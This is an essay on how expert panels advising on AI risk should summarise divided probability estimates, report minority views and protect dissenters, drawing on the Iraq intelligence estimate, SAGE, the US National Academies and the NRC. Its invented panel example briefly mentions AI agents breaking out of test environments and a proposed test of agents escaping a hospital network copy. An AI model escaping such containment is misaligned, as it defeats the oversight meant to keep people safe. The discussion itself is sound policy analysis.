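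Interest rates are an easier subject than AI risk because committee members soon see what happens to prices and can point to the record if they were right. A dissenter on loss of control may wait decades for such evidence. It therefore seems sensible for an AI panel to publish votes and reasons but keep its discussions private. Moore and MacKenzie also prefer carefully written statements of minority positions to published deliberations, which could make experts less willing to speak openly. Because members may soften their dissent by the time they vote, the published record should include the first ballots, without names if necessary.

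### Nine estimates and one threshold

Suppose the example panel's client is considering a measure that costs £150 million and would prevent a serious incident costing £1 billion. The measure is worth taking if the chance of the incident is above 15%. The nine members still hold their first estimates of 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 60% and 70%.

| Summary | Result | Is acting worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
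| Median | 10% | No |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 14% | No |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | 18% | Yes |
| Mean | 22% | Yes |

The panel members' views are the same in every row, and only the summary differs. Whoever picks the summary therefore decides the advice, and a panel that picks it after seeing the figures can get either answer.

The median ignores how extreme the outer estimates are, so no single member can distort it by exaggerating. A majority vote on whether the chance exceeds 15% gives the same answer as the median, since only three of the nine members think it does. Panels that vote on a threshold are therefore in effect using the median.

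The mean suits a client who thinks each member is equally likely to have the right model, because the chance of an incident is then the average of the nine models' estimates. But one alarmed or strategic member can move the mean a long way.

The geometric mean of the odds, which the *Roots* study used to combine estimates, is 0.168 for the nine members, or a probability of 14%. An advantage of this method is that when new evidence changes everyone's odds by the same factor, it doesn't matter whether the update comes before or after combining. If a test result should double everyone's odds, the combined probability becomes 25% either way, whereas the mean gives 31% if the members update first and 36% if the combined estimate is updated instead. But the geometric mean is very sensitive to estimates near zero. If member 1 said 0.01% instead of 2%, the combined figure would fall from 14% to under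 9%, and a single estimate of exactly zero would make it zero. Sceptics in the *Roots* study gave figures as low as 0.0001%, so a real panel could easily include estimates this close to zero.

The client can learn more by treating the panel as two camps. The seven lower estimates average 9.6% and the two higher ones average 65%. If the client gives the higher camp a chance w of being right, the overall chance of an incident is w × 65% + (1 − w) × 9.6%, which passes 15% when w is about 10%. The minister therefore only has to judge whether there is at least a one-in-ten chance that members 8 and 9 are right. Their reasons can help with that judgment, but the median can't.

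If seven of nine panel members think a serious incident unlikely and two put the chance above one half, an honest drafter might well write "most members think a serious incident unlikely". That sentence is accurate, but a client who reads it would have no reason to ask about the two higher estimates.

The disagreement doesn't always affect the advice. If the measure were cheap enough to be worthwhile at 1%, all nine members would support it, and the panel could simply say so. The secretariat should therefore ask the client for a rough threshold, or show how the advice changes at several thresholds. Before the ballots come in, it should also announce how it will summarise the estimates, and it should print all nine beside the result.

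### Statements drafted by AI

Researchers have begun to test whether a language model can write a text that a divided group will accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) reports the largest test so far, with 5,734 participants in the UK. Members of small groups each wrote an opinion on a political question. One model drafted many group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system picked a winner by applying a voting rule to the predicted rankings. The members criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it.

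Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them clearer and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards. A numerical comparison of the texts showed that successful statements incorporated the dissenters' criticisms while keeping to the majority's position.

These are good results for political questions, where a mediator mostly wants acceptance. An expert panel also needs accuracy, which the experiment didn't measure. A system that selects the wording most members will endorse is also well suited to manufacturing consensus. For the example panel, it might write that members "consider a serious incident unlikely, while recognising significant concerns", which all nine could sign. A statement can resemble what dissenters wrote and still omit the part that would change a decision.

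*Generative Social Choice*, by Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), describes a system that fits a panel better. It produces a small set of statements rather than one, chosen so that each sizeable group of participants has a statement that represents it. In a trial on abortion policy with 100 US residents, 84 said the set of five statements represented them excellently or exceptionally well. On a panel of nine, the secretariat could ask a model for two or three statements, have members sign the one closest to their view, and print the number of signatures beside each. Members 8 and 9 should check their statement before anyone else sees it, since the model may have softened it.

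## Writing disagreement into the report and protecting those who dissent

A client who reads that nine experts estimate a risk at anywhere from 2% to 70% knows that they disagree, but not why or what to do about it. Whether the client finds out depends on how the secretariat words the report and whether members believe they can explain an unpopular view without losing their seat or funding.

### The same dispute, written twice

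A useful account of a dispute gives the number of members on each side, the evidence each side relies on, what would settle the question and what follows for the decision. Suppose the example panel is reporting its estimates to a government that will pay for safeguards if the chance of a serious incident by the end of 2029 is above 15%. A drafter who wants nine signatures might write:

> Most members consider a serious incident unlikely, although some expressed significant concerns. The panel recommends that the government keep the matter under review and encourage further research.

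A drafter who wants to disclose the dispute might write:

> Seven of the nine members put the chance of a serious incident between 2% and 20%, and the other two put it at 60% and 70%. Most of the seven argue that hospitals and power companies can switch to manual control within hours. The other two argue that agents already get out of test environments and that companies keep giving them more access. The safeguards are worth their cost if the chance is above 15%. Three members put it above 15%, five put it below, and one puts it at exactly 15%. A six-month attempt to make agents break out of a copy of a hospital's network would cost about £2 million. If an agent succeeded, two more members would support the safeguards, making a majority. All nine recommend paying for this test before deciding.

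Both paragraphs are accurate, but only the longer one gives the minister something to do.

The disclosed version is several times longer, so the summary needs its own sentence, such as "Three of nine members would act now, and a £2 million test could raise that to five."

### Likelihood, evidence and agreement

Two risks can have the same probability and very different evidence behind them. The IPCC therefore uses separate scales. Its likelihood scale gives words a numerical meaning, so that "likely" means a chance of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Its confidence scale runs from very low to very high, and depends on how good the evidence is and how far it agrees. A panel on AI could go further and show all three judgements side by side, as in these invented ratings:

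| Statement | Likelihood | Evidence | Agreement among members |
|---|---|---|---|
| A given hospital will lose all power for a day next year | 1% | Strong: decades of records | High |
| An AI agent will break out of a company's test environment next year | 90–97% | Strong: several earlier cases | High |
| An AI agent will cause a serious incident by the end of 2029 | 2–70% | Limited: artificial tests and no past cases | Low |

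As a summary of the last row, "the evidence is too thin to narrow this range" is safer than "low confidence", which a hurried reader could take to mean that an incident is improbable. The members can't tell how likely an incident is, and the true chance could be far above or below the middle of their range.

Readers also misjudge the likelihood words. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's terms on people in 24 countries in 2014, and found that readers took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended. A panel that calls a 3% risk "very unlikely" may therefore alarm people more than it means to, and one that calls a risk "very likely" may alarm them too little. Printing the numerical range next to the word brought readers closer to the intended meaning, so panels can reduce the problem by printing it every time, not just in a key at the front.

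### The dissent in the Iraq estimate

Even a well-written dissent may not reach the people who need it. In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted on authorising war with Iraq, the US intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraqi weapons. Most agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade. Their confidence was "moderate", according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a later official inquiry. Their main evidence was that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium.

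The dissent by the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research, printed in the *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), is a good model for a minority statement. The bureau accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and that Iraq might be rebuilding its programme, but did not think the evidence made "a compelling case". It considered the tubes far more likely to be for artillery rockets, because Iraq wanted so many, tested them in an unusual way and made little effort to hide the purchases. Energy Department experts had also found the tubes poorly suited to centrifuges. The bureau declined to predict when Iraq might have a weapon, because it did not see an active programme.

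The bureau was right about the tubes. After the invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991, and that the tubes were most likely meant for rockets.

The phrase "most agencies" included the Energy Department, which agreed that Iraq had restarted its programme, although its own experts rejected the majority's main evidence. A separate count for each important piece of evidence would have shown this disagreement. An AI panel could likewise ask its members whether the safety tests were realistic, as well as whether the model is safe.

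The bureau's doubts were also easy to miss. On page 24 the estimate described Iraq as "vigorously trying to procure uranium ore", but the bureau's view that reports of a search for uranium in Africa were "highly dubious" appeared in an annex on page 84.

The unclassified version that the CIA released a week before the vote showed the public even less. Jessica Mathews and Jeff Miller compared the two texts in the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004). The public version left out the dissents of the State Department, the Energy Department and the Air Force, and generally used "most analysts" where the agencies had disagreed. It also dropped the confidence ratings and removed "we judge" or "we assess" from five main findings, which presented opinions as facts. Some of the cuts, however, made the threat look smaller.

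George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, later said that "alternative views were shared" with the administration, according to the New York Times. According to an appendix published by the Australian Parliament, the White House released excerpts of the classified text only in July 2003, after the invasion was over. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had distorted the analysts' judgements. It blamed weak evidence, poor analysis and a failure to tell policymakers how little the agencies knew.

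The easiest safeguard is for members to approve every version of their advice, including the summary, slides and press release. Members who dissented should check how each version describes their dissent.

### The UK's pandemic advisers

During the Covid-19 pandemic, UK ministers relied on the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which reported its members' collective view. Early on, the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse calculated that about half of the population could be infected within roughly a year, which would at least double the death rate and overwhelm the health service. Two prominent scientists, Jeremy Farrar and Neil Ferguson, agreed with this reading of the data. But Woolhouse told the public inquiry that the minutes of SAGE and its subcommittees in January and February 2020 did not convey how serious and urgent the situation was, according to NHS Providers' *Covid-19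 public inquiry module 2 week 3*.

A submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) defended SAGE, arguing that the group's job was to advise, that politicians were responsible for weighing science against other considerations, and that SAGE had been fully transparent in publishing its minutes and evidence. This is a reasonable defence of the division of labour, but publishing minutes helps only if they record what members thought.

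The Inquiry's report on decision-making came out in November 2025. East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reproduces recommendations and lessons from it, including open recruitment of experts to SAGE, places for the devolved administrations, and a clear explanation of the limits of the data for decision-makers. These would improve who takes part and how uncertainty is communicated, but they do not by themselves ensure that ministers hear a minority view.

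Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser in early 2020, accused the Inquiry of rewriting history. According to the BBC, he said scientists had been "completely wrong" on most of the big questions at the start of 2020 and had advised against serious restrictions. Cummings has his own record to defend, but his complaint is compatible with Woolhouse's, because a panel's overall advice can understate a risk even when some members are alarmed. SAGE could have added a line to each set of minutes giving the worst outcome any member was prepared to defend, with that member's reasons.

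### How readers react to disagreement

Many panels hide their disputes because they fear losing readers' trust. The evidence is mixed. Dissent can lower support for a policy, as Dang notes, but precise figures for uncertainty seem to reduce trust only slightly.

The form of the disclosure probably explains much of the difference. Gustafson and Rice reviewed 48 experiments in 2020 and found that error ranges and probabilities mostly had no effect on audiences or a positive one, while reports of scientists in conflict tended to have negative effects. A panel has some control over this. It can write "Our estimates run from 2% to 70%, and this test would narrow them," which is closer to an error range than to a report of conflict such as "Experts clash over AI threat."

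If the evidence for an expensive measure is weak, people who learn this should support it less. But reporting disagreement does harm when readers mistake a dispute about one point for a dispute about everything, so the panel should begin its report with what all its members accept.

Experiments on the public may not show much about how officials respond to dissent. Tenet's account suggests that the US administration knew about the dissent over Iraq's aluminum tubes and went to war anyway. Disclosing dissent may therefore not be enough to change what officials decide.

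### Minority statements at the US National Academies

The US National Academies and their operating arm, the National Research Council (NRC), have long allowed dissent. The Academies' guide for committee members, reproduced in the EPA's *NRC Report Development Procedures* (2016), gives every member the right to issue a dissenting opinion. It advises members to seek consensus, but not by substantially weakening their analysis, and suggests that explaining a disagreement may be more valuable than unanimous conclusions too limited to help anyone.

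Members rarely use the right. In *John Lott Responds*, a reply published by Volokh, the economist John Lott counted two dissents in 236 reports over ten years. Lott was a party to one of these disputes and had reason to stress how unusual the dissent was, but minority reports were also rare at the NIH conferences.

The right to publish a dissent may be useful even if nobody uses it. Dang describes the Many Smiles Collaboration, a group of 21 psychology laboratories with opposing views on whether facial expressions affect emotions. The organisers agreed in advance that dissenters could publish their objections alongside the paper. Nobody needed to, because the paper covered their disagreements, but the organisers reported that the arrangement had made members more confident about taking part.

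The dissent that Lott welcomed came from the political scientist James Q. Wilson, a member of a committee that reviewed research on guns. The committee found the evidence too fragile to determine the effects of "right-to-carry" laws, which make it easier to carry a concealed handgun in some American states. Wilson agreed about most crimes but thought the studies showed that the laws reduce murder.

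The National Research Council's *Firearms and Violence* (2005) includes both Wilson's dissent and the committee's reply. In the reply, the committee first notes that the dispute concerns one part of one chapter, then explains why the other members were not persuaded. Most estimates showed fewer murders, but some showed more, and when the committee counted only the first five years after each law, the trend for murder reversed. Reasonable researchers chose different control variables, and the committee saw no scientific way to tell which choice was right. It also conceded that Wilson might be right. Readers can learn more about the state of the evidence from the dissent and reply together than from either alone.

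### When a minority statement becomes a weapon

The National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, soon used the dissent in *The Non-Smoking Gun* (2005). It quoted Wilson's objection to the word "fragile", asked whether more study was needed, and argued against gun control in general, although Wilson's dissent covered only one type of law and one crime.

But leaving the dissent out would not have solved the problem. Lott also emphasized in his reply that the committee as a whole could not identify any gun regulation that reduced violence. Opponents of a policy can use a majority's uncertainty as easily as a minority's objection. Suppressing a dissent can also make it more newsworthy. Five members of an American panel on high blood pressure disagreed with its treatment target for people aged 60 and over. They later published their view in a different journal, where doctors read it without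 the panel's answer alongside it.

Some simple rules make dissents harder to misuse. The *Guidelines for Dissenting Report(s)* of a US commission on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, limited each dissent to one page. Only a voting member could write one, under their own name and affiliation, and it had to explain a vote against a specific recommendation. Members could write a joint dissent within the same one-page limit.

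A one-page dissent is enough to prevent a rival report, but it may be too short for a technical argument. The State Department bureau needed a longer annex to set out its case on Iraq. An AI panel could give dissenters one page in the main report and put their supporting analysis in an annex. It could also require them to state which of the majority's findings they accept and what they would do differently. Someone who wants to block a law could still quote the report as saying the panel was divided, but the report might also show that the minority wanted a stricter law.

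Dang also argues that authors should sign both majority and minority reports so that readers can see whose interests might be involved. Signing discourages members who have been recruited to spread doubt, but it also exposes a junior researcher who criticises a likely employer. A panel can compromise by having members sign by default and letting those with good reason use a number instead of their name, as long as the secretariat publishes any financial interest that bears on the question.

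### Objecting inside a nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has one of the best-documented systems for protecting people who disagree with their own organisation. Employees can formally refuse to agree to a draft ("non-concurrence") or file a "differing professional opinion" against a position the agency has already taken. The NRC (2004) promised an independent review by knowledgeable people, protection from retaliation, and recognition for employees whose opinions made a significant contribution.

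NRC employees filed 28 differing professional opinions between 2004 and 2014 (NRC, 2014). The agency surveyed the 12 filers who still worked there, and nine answered. All nine felt that managers had heard them, seven thought the process had improved the final decision, and six had received an award. These are good results, but the survey left out anyone who had quit, and people who were treated badly are more likely to leave.

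The rest of the staff were less confident. In a survey of the whole agency, 15% said they would be unwilling to use the process. 18% worried that using it could affect their careers and 46% were unsure, which leaves about a third who thought it would do them no harm.

There is some evidence that they were right to worry. An audit by the NRC's inspector general in 2000 had already found a strong perception among staff that filing would damage their careers. It also found that some cases had dragged on for years. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reports that Senator Edward Markey said whistleblowers from many of the agency's offices felt "systematically retaliated against". A spokesman replied that not all formal objections ended badly.

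*NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) describes an internal NRC study that found there may have been five reports of reprisal in three years. The agency now handles ten or fewer formal objections a year. If the rate was similar then, and all five reports followed formal objections, at least one objector in six reported a reprisal. In a 2015 survey, 68% of staff said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 20% had heard of a colleague who received a negative reaction in the past year. Lochbaum worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the agency, but the figures are the agency's own. He also notes that one result, in which 100% of filers in 2016 reported negative consequences, may have come from a single person.

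The number of objections doesn't show whether such a system works. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) observes that the number can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. Few objections may mean that colleagues settle their disputes informally, or that they are afraid to object.

Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission cut its target for deciding a differing professional opinion from 135 working days to between 11 and 21. Reviewers will work on nothing else until they finish, and a new tool will rank each objection by its importance for safety. The old pace was too slow, since an answer that comes months after a decision has taken effect is of little use. But the dissenter and the managers may disagree about how important the issue is, so a low ranking at the start could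 decide the dispute.

The agency tried the new procedure on two non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 working days. It is too early to tell whether the quicker answers are good. Congress may provide an outside check. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) in September, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray asked the agency for every formal objection to its current overhaul of nuclear regulation, along with the managers' replies.

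### The duty to reply

In the Team B and Israeli unit cases, nobody of suitable rank had to answer the critics in writing. Other organisations routinely require such answers. Harrison reports that at the FDA's drug centre, a decision-maker who goes against a recommendation must write a memo explaining why. The agency's staff survey results also improved after it made differing opinions more visible.

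The National Academies have a similar duty in their review process. Outside experts comment anonymously on each draft, and the committee must respond to every comment, though it need not agree. One or two independent monitors then check the responses. Under current rules, the comments stay confidential after publication, so readers can't see which objections the committee rejected.

A panel on AI could combine the two. The majority would answer each minority statement in the report, and an outsider would check that the reply addressed the argument. The client would then have a fixed time, perhaps 60 days, to publish its own answer. Panel members don't have a job to lose, but a convener can stop sending them documents or quietly decide not to reappoint them. To protect dissenters, the convener could promise to give written reasons to an outside body, such as a national academy, before dropping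 a member who has dissented.

### Experts who have seen a company's data

A company that shows its test logs to a panel will reasonably want the members to sign a confidentiality agreement, because the logs may contain customers' data or reveal how to defeat a safeguard. But a broad agreement can also prevent a member from explaining a dissent, because the most important evidence is often not public.

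Secrecy rules can also protect an organisation from embarrassment. When Lochbaum asked for the nuclear regulator's study of reprisals, the agency blacked out a page of survey results, saying this would protect the employees who had answered. He obtained an uncensored copy from another source and found only percentages. Percentages can reveal a person's answer when only one person responds, but the agency could have released the results for the nine people who replied in 2013.

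A convener should therefore negotiate the agreement before appointing members, and look for these terms:

- The agreement lists what is secret, such as security weaknesses and personal data, and everything else is open.
- The company may check a draft for items on the list, within ten working days, and a neutral person settles any dispute.
- Members may always publish their conclusions and estimates, and state that these rest partly on confidential evidence. Their full reasons go to the client in a closed annex.
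- Nothing in the agreement forbids members to criticise the company or to report a danger to a regulator.

The Academies' practice supports a narrow right of review. Their committees can hear proprietary information in closed session, but sponsors get no opportunity to suggest changes to a report.

These terms would also help the EU's scientific panel. If the three members allowed to read a company's documents split two to one over how to interpret a test log, the other 57 would have to vote on evidence they can't see. Each of the three could write a short account of the dispute for the other members. The company could check these accounts for secrets but not review their conclusions.
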